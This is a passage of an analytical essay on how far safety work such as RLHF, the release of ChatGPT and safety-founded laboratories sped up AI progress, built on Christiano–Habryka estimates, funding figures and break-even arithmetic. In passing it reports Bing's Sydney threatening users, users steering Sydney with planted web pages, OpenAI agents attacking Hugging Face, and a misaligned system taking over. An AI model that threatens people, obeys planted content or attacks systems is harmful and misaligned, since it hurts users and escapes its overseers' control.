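That same year, Fu, Dao and colleagues drew on this work in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to try to improve a rival design called a state-space model. These models carry forward a running summary of a text instead of looking back over all of it, so they need less computation to process long texts, but they had been worse at language than transformers. To find out why, Fu and colleagues turned the induction pattern into a simple exercise. The model is given a special symbol followed by another token, and when the symbol appears again, it must recall the token that followed it the first time. They also used a similar exercise with several pairs to remember.

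Existing state-space models did poorly on the exercises, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, that could retain earlier tokens and compare them with later ones. H3 matched attention on the exercises and came close to a transformer at predicting web text. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer. The paper on a well-known successor, Mamba (2023), reused the induction exercise as a test.

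The designers borrowed a way to diagnose a weakness, but the mathematics of state-space models and the methods for running them efficiently came from capability research. The second exercise, associative recall, was also older than the work on induction heads, so the designers might have found the same weakness without help from interpretability. Fu and colleagues do not estimate how much time the borrowed exercise saved them.

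## Estimates of how far RLHF and ChatGPT moved the arrival date

Experiments on individual models can't show how many days sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of RLHF. One of the few public attempts to estimate this was an argument in early 2023 between Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on human preferences, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Both were guessing, but they explained enough of their reasoning for others to redo the calculations.

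Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In a footnote he added to *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) long after publishing it, he guessed that this work and his part in training OpenAI's early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years. He thought this might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days). He wrote that this would probably put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. His work on the language models worried him more than his work on RLHF.

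Christiano thought RLHF still mattered little to AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many obvious faults. He also expected safety researchers in general to cause only a small part of capability progress, because they are few, are not trying to speed AI up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less than the last.

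ChatGPT had been out for eight weeks when the post appeared. Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

### From dollars to weeks

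Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment in 2023. Habryka put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft. An extra $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent of the total, an increase Christiano was willing to accept. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Overall, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

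Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI, and guessed that this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as ordinary AI spending. He allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far more intense. He also worried that Microsoft and Google were less careful than the existing laboratories and would make AI harder to regulate. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

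The estimates are easy to confuse because they answer different questions.

| Who | What they imagine removing from history | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The investment and rivalry ChatGPT caused | 8 to 16 weeks |

None of these estimates covers RLHF as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's view implies a much smaller share, because he thought ChatGPT would have done nearly as well without RLHF.

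### RLHF or the chat window

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation and made it easy for anyone to try. Most people had also not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, so ChatGPT surprised them. He expected that supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good example dialogues, would have produced almost the same reaction.

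Habryka doubted this because he thought developers would have struggled to write enough good examples and to stop a supervised model from saying offensive things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models OpenAI already sold to programmers were "fundamentally the same technology", with RLHF as perhaps a small difference. This seems to favour Christiano's view. But a small technical difference can matter a great deal to customers, as it did when contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3.

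Christiano's main evidence was a comparison of two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out just before ChatGPT, using a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Both models learned from human ratings, so it can show what reinforcement learning added but not what human feedback added. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models, which could have widened or narrowed the difference. Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. Another participant suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how bad its worst outputs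 could be.

Habryka thought he saw an example of this in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method after RLHF had produced a chatbot that no company could sell.

That conclusion depends on Branwen's guess being right. Even then, Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. One participant pointed out that Sydney repeated itself far more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which was trained with RLHF. Branwen added that Sydney could search the web, so users could steer it by planting pages for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data might explain Sydney's behavior, but offered to bet that more supervised training would not make Sydney as well behaved as ChatGPT.

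The best-informed account came later, from John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT. In May 2024, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an outside developer able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, and people would have had to correct the model's own answers and retrain it several times, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. He also thought adding a chat window to OpenAI's existing instruction-following model would have come fairly close, although it was worse at getting facts right and recognising its own limits.

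Schulman's account supports Christiano's claim that supervised training could have replaced most of what reinforcement learning did for ChatGPT, and Habryka's view that the substitute would have been hard to build. It does not show that ChatGPT could have done without human feedback, because the corrections in Schulman's alternative are also human feedback, and the existing model he mentions already used reinforcement learning.

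### Whether someone else would soon have done it

Christiano said he had never thought the development of RLHF depended on alignment researchers. He thought others would have developed it once it mattered commercially, and that doing it earlier let researchers start sooner on the harder problems that follow. He said Schulman, who had specialised in reinforcement learning and moved to language models after GPT-3's success, would have built something equally good anyway.

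Habryka found this example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if persuaded that it would speed up commercial AI. He wanted to see RLHF teams that were independent of Christiano and his colleagues. The only other laboratory he knew of with such a system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. He also noted that GPT-3 had been available for a year and a half without anyone else building a ChatGPT. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

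Another participant thought RLHF researchers had no good defence, because their research achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner or in a different way. That is right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm from RLHF research as well as the benefit.

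Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, disputed the replaceability argument three weeks after Christiano's post. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that companies find obvious improvements quickly only when many well-informed people are competing to find them. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked on the most advanced models, and those who did were under little commercial pressure. For example, Conjecture says users of the text game AI Dungeon knew that language models do better when told to reason step by step, a few years before the method became widely known.

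Conjecture also argues that a small early step has large effects later, because AI progress is roughly exponential until a line of research runs out. The effect on capability does grow over time, but the effect on the arrival date does not. Suppose capability doubles every year and a new method raises it by 2 percent. This puts the world about ten days ahead, and it is still ten days ahead after capability has grown a thousandfold, although the gap in capability is then a thousand times larger. If someone else would have found the method six months later, the lead disappears at that point unless the head start has caused something lasting, such as a larger research budget.

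Conjecture also objects that small accelerations will add up if every alignment researcher excuses them. This is a fair warning, but multiplying Christiano's few days by the number of alignment researchers would probably overstate the total. He thought he was among the 100 people who had sped up AI most, so a typical alignment researcher presumably contributed far less. Conjecture wants an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment, partly because money and prestige encourage people to come up with cases that are merely plausible. This standard would guard against wishful thinking, but it would also rule out projects that probably pass the break-even test by a modest margin.

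### How much one product can explain

Christiano made a more general objection to crediting ChatGPT with $10 billion. Many other things affected AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, Google's early decision not to build the largest models it could, the release of GPT-3 and better chips. If people credit each of these with a very large effect, the total will be far larger than the actual variation in investment.

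Habryka tried to show that his figure was within the limit. He guessed that AI investment varies by about 50 percent from year to year and that half of this variation depends on which products succeed. Given his estimate of total investment, that half would be $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of it.

Christiano then corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. When influences are independent, their variances add up rather than their sizes, because some raise investment while others lower it. If investment typically swings by $100 billion, there can be 100 independent influences of $10 billion each, since 100 × 10² = 100². ChatGPT's $10 billion would account for only 1 percent of the variance. There could be at most two influences of $60 billion, however, since each would account for 36 percent.

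One participant thought Habryka's total was much too high. If four large technology companies each spent $50 billion a year on AI, that would pay for about 55,000 staff and their equipment at each company, when those companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. The participant suggested about $50 billion for all four together. With Habryka's $100 billion for new companies, the total is $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion is about 7 percent of that. But if ChatGPT accounts for 8 to 20 percent of product-driven variation, as Habryka argued, its dollar contribution shrinks in proportion to the total, and its share stays at 2 to 5 percent.

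### Which assumption changes the weeks most

Neither man showed how he converted a percentage increase in investment into weeks, but a simple calculation gives similar results. Suppose ChatGPT added $10 billion to $350 billion of AI investment for one year, and each extra 1 percent of investment speeds up capability research by half a percent. Investment rises by 2.9 percent and research goes 1.4 percent faster, so by the end of the year it is about five days ahead. This fits Christiano's guess of less than a week for a one-year increase.

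| Change to the starting assumptions | Days gained |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Total investment is $500 billion | 4 |
| Total investment is $200 billion | 9 |
| Each extra 1 percent of investment speeds up research by 1 percent | 10 |
| The extra money counts four times as much as other AI spending | 21 |
| The increase lasts three and a half months | 1.5 |
| The increase lasts five years, at 2.9 percent a year | 26 |
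| It lasts five years and the money counts four times as much | 104 |

The last row comes to almost 15 weeks, near the top of Habryka's range. His multiplier matters a lot, but how long the increase lasts matters more, since going from three and a half months to five years multiplies the result by about 17. The results are in days of progress at the 2023 pace, so a one-year increase would bring AGI forward by fewer days if research is much faster by the time AGI arrives.

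GPT-4 was released three and a half months after ChatGPT. Christiano expected the public to realise how good language models had become when GPT-4 was released, if not before. Schulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that OpenAI already had impressive versions that followed instructions, so its release probably did not depend on ChatGPT's success. GPT-4 could therefore have caused the excitement if ChatGPT had not been released. But those versions used the same training methods as OpenAI's other instruction-following models, including RLHF, so a world without RLHF would have had neither product.

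The 1.5-day figure also depends on the assumption that investors would have caught up as soon as GPT-4 appeared. They might instead have started the same boom three and a half months late and stayed that far behind. If AI progress depended entirely on that boom, AGI would arrive about 15 weeks later, rather than 1.5 days later.

### Investment through 2026

AI investment has grown so much since 2023 that $10 billion now looks small. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest technology companies together spend $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, after growing that spending by 75 percent a year. They would then spend $10 billion about every five days.

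If ChatGPT started a boom of that size, Habryka's figure was far too low. If spending had followed the same path three and a half months later, it would be about 15 percent lower at any given time, so ChatGPT would account for roughly $105 billion of the spending assumed for 2026 alone. But if the boom happened because language models had become useful enough to justify it, GPT-4 or a competitor would soon have started it, and ChatGPT's lasting contribution could be close to zero.

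The spending record can't show which explanation is right, because both predict rapid growth after 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out so close together that annual totals can't separate their effects. Records of what executives decided in the months between the two releases would help show how ChatGPT influenced them, but not what they would have done after seeing GPT-4. Totals for buildings and equipment also differ from what Habryka was estimating, because they include purchases unrelated to AI and leave out salaries.

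### Christiano's later view

In the footnote he added to his post, Christiano did not consider it a major harm if he had brought public excitement about AI forward by a week, partly because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. That reason assumes that safety work grows in response to AI progress. If a project moves both AI progress and the growth of safety work a week earlier, the lost week is an early one, when little safety work was being done. If the safety field grows on its own schedule, the lost week comes at the end and matters much more.

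In October 2023, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good by speeding up AI, though he was unsure. He thought it had done much less harm than speeding up AI in general, because the world had started preparing much faster after ChatGPT came out. He also guessed that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, researchers would later make up half to two-thirds of the delay. If gains from acceleration fade in the same way, Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would shrink to about 3 to 8.

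In the same interview, Christiano argued that alignment research could never do net harm if the only reason to want slower AI were to have more time for alignment research. This is true of the field as a whole, because extra time adds no safety knowledge if nobody is doing safety research, but a single project can still fail the break-even test. Christiano thought alignment work could be harmful because governments also use the time to prepare.

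To apply the break-even test to his estimate of his own effect, suppose he sped up AI by 0.3 percent from 2017 to 2020. Suppose also that 100 people worked on alignment in those years and that the field will be producing ten times as much by the time dangerous AI arrives. If the lost days come at the end, he had to contribute 3 percent of the field's output in those four years to break even, as much as three average researchers. That is plausible for someone who led the early work on RLHF, provided researchers learned something from it that they needed to know early.

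Christiano found this proviso the most convincing argument against his work's impact. He had hoped that RLHF would lead quickly to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But most of this follow-up work did not do well with GPT-3, and it needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Alignment researchers could have spent those years on methods that worked with smaller models and waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

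## Money and staff drawn in by laboratories founded on safety

Christiano and Habryka argued about a single product, but the investment channel also works through whole companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) all promised safety when they started. How much they have sped up AI depends on where the money and engineers they attracted would otherwise have gone.

### What the founders promised and who paid

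OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In the announcement, its founders wrote that human-level AI could greatly benefit or damage society, and that they wanted a leading research group to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help it instead.

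Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, calling it an AI safety and research company that would build systems people could steer and understand. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two others in June 2024. They said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

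All three were small at first compared with the rest of the industry. The table's comparison figures come from a 2018 New York Times report on AI salaries and from Stanford University's AI Index, whose 2024 total also includes takeovers.

| | Early backers | Early money | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services | $1 billion pledged in 2015, of which donors gave roughly $135 million | Google's DeepMind spent $138 million on staff in 2016 alone |
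| Anthropic | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt | $124 million in 2021 | 0.13 percent of that year's $93.5 billion of private AI investment |
| SSI | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global | $1 billion in 2024 | 0.4 percent of that year's $252 billion of corporate AI investment |

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had raised another $2 billion by April 2025. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft that year, and raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

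Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company and some existing shareholders raised a record $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and that about $79.4 billion of this goes to Anthropic. Another $26 billion came from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The opening price valued the company at about $2 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares.

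These sums are weak evidence of acceleration until Anthropic spends them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. But large cash reserves make suppliers willing to build for a customer. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months.

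### Where Anthropic's compute goes

According to the S-1 registration statement it published in October 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year. The table shows the breakdown by use from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which combines figures from the filing with the outlet's own estimates.

| Use | Cost | Share of compute spending |
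|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
| Free users (estimate) | at most $0.64 billion | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% |

The 73 percent that did not go to paying customers includes free use, the company's own use of Claude, and safety work, so it is not a measure of capability research. Even free use is partly a way to win business. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic tells investors that people who like Claude go on to promote it at work.

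Gan estimates that the share for paying customers was at most 38 percent in 2025. Gan also cites outside estimates that research and development took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending that year and about half of OpenAI's. Those estimates don't separate safety research from capability research either, so they can't show whether a company founded on safety uses its chips more cautiously than its rivals.

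Anthropic's accounts show that sales can now pay for its research, which investors used to fund. In the first half of 2025, the company had $1.16 billion in revenue and kept about 2 percent of it after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That left some $23 million towards at least $1.2 billion of compute for training, research and internal use, so investors covered nearly all of it. A year later, Anthropic kept 66 percent of $16.29 billion, or about $10.8 billion, which was more than enough to cover the $5.93 billion it then spent on that compute. If a reputation for safety speeds up Anthropic's research today, it probably does so mainly through sales.

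### Why it matters whether the money is additional

Money is additional if it would not otherwise have gone into developing advanced AI, and diverted if another developer would have received it. Only additional money raises the industry's total funding, but diverted money can still change the pace of development if the laboratory that receives it spends it on different research.

Suppose again that the largest technology companies invest $700 billion a year and that each extra 1 percent of investment speeds up capability research by half a percent, and that the $69.8 billion Anthropic owes over 12 months counts towards the total.

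| Share of Anthropic's $69.8 billion that is additional | Increase in total investment | Increase in capability pace | Days gained in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Half | 5.2% | 2.6% | 10 |
| All | 11.1% | 5.5% | 20 |

To meet the simple break-even condition, Anthropic would have to raise the world's safety pace by 0.5 percent in the first row and 5.5 percent in the last. Its safety teams probably do more than 5.5 percent of the world's alignment research, but only the research they would not have done at another employer counts. The calculation probably overstates the direct effect because some of the chips will serve customers. It leaves out any extra spending by rivals.

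### Investors

The best evidence on additional capital would be records of what else each investor was considering. Data on whether total AI funding rose when a safety laboratory raised money, without a matching fall at its rivals, would also help. Neither is public in enough detail to settle the question, but the identity of the backers offers some clues.

Anthropic's first funding round is the strongest example of a safety-focused laboratory drawing additional money into AI development. Two of its investors, Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had spent years funding work on AI risk. They might otherwise have given the money to safety research, in which case the round moved money from safety work elsewhere into AI development. But Tallinn had already invested in another AI company, DeepMind. He told Semafor in 2023 that he was glad to have a laboratory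 focused on safety but that creating another laboratory was also proliferation.

Much of the later money came from companies already committed to AI. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. Without Anthropic, they could have spent the money on their own models. When chips are scarce, other developers would have rented most of the chips Anthropic uses.

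That argument is weaker for chips that nobody has made yet. Anthropic has agreed to pay Broadcom about $161 billion over five years to rent Google-designed chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and contracts of that size can persuade suppliers to expand. It has also agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, a rival developer. That deal diverts computing power from a rival if SpaceXAI would have used the chips for its own models, but adds computing power if SpaceXAI bought them because it had found a tenant.

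### Staff

Recruits add to capability research if they would otherwise have worked outside the field. They can also add to it indirectly if their previous employer replaces them with somebody from outside the field. Career histories and rejected job offers would help to show where recruits would otherwise have worked, and the previous employer's staffing records would help to show who replaced them.

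At all three laboratories, most of the founders came from other AI work. Sutskever left Google for OpenAI in 2015, and Anthropic's founders had led some of OpenAI's most important research, including GPT-3. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. These moves mostly divert people already working in AI, though they can also spread methods between companies and push up salaries. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to the New York Times, and pay on that scale gives people in other fields a reason to retrain.

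Some recruits probably came into AI because of safety. The careers charity 80,000 Hours spent years advising people to work on AI risk, and listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Recruits who would otherwise have become doctors or physicists enlarged the AI workforce, and any who later moved from safety to product work added to capabilities. There is no public count of how many made that move, and they would have to be a sizeable part of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees to make much difference.

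### Rivals

A rival's increase in AI spending is additional if the safety laboratory caused it and the rival did not take the money from other AI projects. Companies have many reasons to spend more on AI, so internal messages from the time are much better evidence of what caused an increase than the order of events is.

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later released in a court case, that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI was therefore a response to a rival. In June 2019, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, in a message also released in a court case, that he had been wrong to dismiss the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. He had become very worried once they turned to language models, and he thought Microsoft was years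 behind. Microsoft invested in OpenAI the next month. Google's lead seems to have worried Scott most, so Microsoft might have spent more on AI even without OpenAI, but OpenAI gave it a ready-made way to catch up.

Anthropic may have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, even while holding back its own model. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, the founding of Anthropic contributed to any effect ChatGPT had on AI investment, and Anthropic could not have prevented this by being more cautious about its own releases.

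### Customers

A sale won by trust brings new money into AI if the customer would not otherwise have bought a competing product. A good test would be to ask buyers in banks or hospitals whether they had ruled out AI until a supplier convinced them it was safe. If they were choosing between Claude and ChatGPT, the sale only moved money from one developer to another.

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that the company's commercial success follows from its work on safety. He has an obvious interest in this being true. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) instead credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers.

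The timing of Anthropic's growth also suggests that trust explains only a small part of it. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic already had a reputation for safety before this growth, whereas its models had become much better at writing software. Mowshowitz attributes slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers' disappointment with several models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. Safety may still have been necessary for some sales, since a company will not let an unreliable system edit its software, but other developers also have strong reasons to make their products reliable.

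### Warnings that recruited builders

People who warned about AI may have drawn money and talent into building it before any of these laboratories existed. Altman made the best-known version of this claim in a February 2023 Twitter post about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

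Altman was partly teasing a critic, but independent evidence supports the part about DeepMind. Its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Thiel's fund became one of their first investors. Few other investors in 2010 would have backed a company that openly aimed to build AGI, so this small sum is more likely than the later billions to have been money that would not otherwise have gone into building AGI.

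DeepMind's early start may have saved the company years while bringing the field as a whole forward by much less. From 2012 onwards, neural networks were improving so fast at recognising images and speech that large companies were hiring the leading researchers regardless of what anyone thought about AGI. Altman's claim also leaves out that the same warnings led to most of the alignment research whose benefits are counted in the break-even condition.

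### The case for safety-minded developers at the frontier

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic justified building powerful models by arguing that safety researchers need access to large models, since some dangers appear only in them, and that a company with leading models has more influence over industry standards and governments. This argument is strongest if other companies would build such models anyway.

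There is some evidence that Anthropic influenced other laboratories' safety policies. In September 2023, it published a policy that tied further development to safety measures, including a commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments that they would do the same. Outside groups had also been promoting the idea, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for its spread.

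Critics answer that each new laboratory makes cooperation harder. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation and turned the issue into a contest over who would control AI. On this view, a developer's good intentions matter less than the competition it adds. Similarly, teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take fewer precautions as their number grows.

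Anthropic's record gives the critics some support. In *Core Views*, it said that it did not want to speed up capability progress and generally kept its capability research private for this reason. A month later, TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that the model beat its competitors on most common tests. Anthropic had not publicly promised never to lead, but a company trying not to accelerate capabilities would not normally advertise that it was ahead.

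The standards have also weakened under competition. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with one that no longer commits it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But every company can use the same argument to continue while the race is close, when a pause would be most useful.

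### Amodei's call to slow down

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His other main concern was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been investigating the attack since July.

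According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, Amodei defended Anthropic's earlier strategy as a middle way between leaving the technology to authoritarian powers and recklessly rushing to build it, but said the risks now called for more prudence. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment.

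Anthropic committed to only one of Amodei's proposals without waiting for others to act. The company would give outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and let them report incidents. The rest of the plan needed cooperation between countries and coordination between companies, for which Amodei wanted antitrust exemptions.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry should pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He did not think companies needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis and Nadella were also supportive, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, and other critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies, as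 Fudenberg and Koh note.

Many of the companies' own staff had already made a similar call. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow development. They said competition put each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic's registration statement reflects that pressure. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company does not intend to pace development on its own beyond admitting evaluators, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. But The Indian Express reports from the same filing that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. After the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not "bend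 to either business or political pressure". This promise is stronger than the February policy, but it lets Anthropic judge when it is confident enough.

If an extra year is as valuable as Amodei believes, then any time lost to Anthropic's growth was valuable too. In the illustration above, that loss is at most about 20 days for each year of spending, before counting rivals' responses. Anthropic could offset 20 days by raising the chance of a one-year slowdown by about 5.5 percentage points. It is uncertain whether it has done so, because Altman said that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks before Amodei's essay appeared.

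## Whether earlier capabilities also speed up safety research

Amodei wanted an extra year for alignment research before models became critically capable. If researchers learn much faster from stronger systems, a year spent working with weak ones is less valuable, and a project that brings stronger systems forward makes up for some of the research time lost.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two ways earlier capabilities could speed up safety research. Stronger models are better subjects for study, because researchers can't be sure that what they learn from a weak system will hold for a superhuman one. Stronger models can also do safety research themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and use it to align more powerful systems. Google DeepMind has said that future AI might improve human oversight or replace it.

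But stronger models help only if companies let safety researchers use them. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its plan, which reportedly never received the 20 percent of computing power the company had promised. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to make this worse, since competing companies have reason to assign both people and AI systems to capabilities work.

### Which months disappear

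Suppose dangerous AI is five years away. In each of the first 48 months, safety researchers produce one unit of knowledge. In each of the last 12, they have much stronger systems and produce five units, for a total of 108. If dangerous AI then arrives a month sooner, the amount of knowledge lost depends on whether that month is cut from the first 48 or the last 12.

| What happens | Units lost | Share of the total |
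|---|---|---|
| An early month disappears and all 12 late months remain | 1 | 0.9% |
| Every stage shrinks in proportion | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| A late month disappears | 5 | 4.6% |

A safety project that causes the acceleration has to add one unit to break even in the top row and five in the bottom row. The acceleration doesn't remove any late months if, for example, a new method makes today's systems useful a month earlier but chip supply still determines the pace of progress in the final year. It does remove a late month if the method only speeds up work on very capable systems.

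One critic of faster development compared it to making all alignment researchers hibernate for some years and then wake up to do the remaining work. The critic thought they could have done a lot in those years, but this loss is the one in the top row, the smallest of the three.

The middle row corresponds to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that faster development leaves less time with the systems at each level of capability. This holds however steeply safety research improves with better systems. If a month with a given system always yields the same amount of knowledge, halving the months at every level halves the total. Speeding up capabilities by 1 percent throughout therefore still reduces safety knowledge by about 1 percent, as in the simple break-even condition. The feedback from better systems to safety research makes this loss smaller only if the acceleration happens mainly in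 the early months, or if whatever speeds up capability research also speeds up safety research.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is a gap between what people could already do with AI and what they have done so far. It can come from unused chips or from methods nobody has yet applied to the best models. The worry is that someone will close the gap suddenly, leaving no time to learn from the systems in between.

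Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. In a passage that Conjecture quotes, he wrote that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI systems for longer, so progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, similarly worried that slowing AI down would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over later, because chips and algorithms would have improved in the meantime.

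On this view, researchers will do most of their useful safety work with systems that are close to dangerous. Withholding RLHF gives them more time with weak systems, but developers then make up part of the delay later, when research time is worth more. In the example above, suppose that withholding a method gives researchers one more month with weak systems, worth one unit. If developers make up half of that delay during the final year, researchers lose half a late month, worth 2.5 units. Dangerous AI arrives two weeks later than it would have, but researchers have learned 1.5 units less by then. Withholding the method helps only if developers make up less than a fifth of the delay in the final year.

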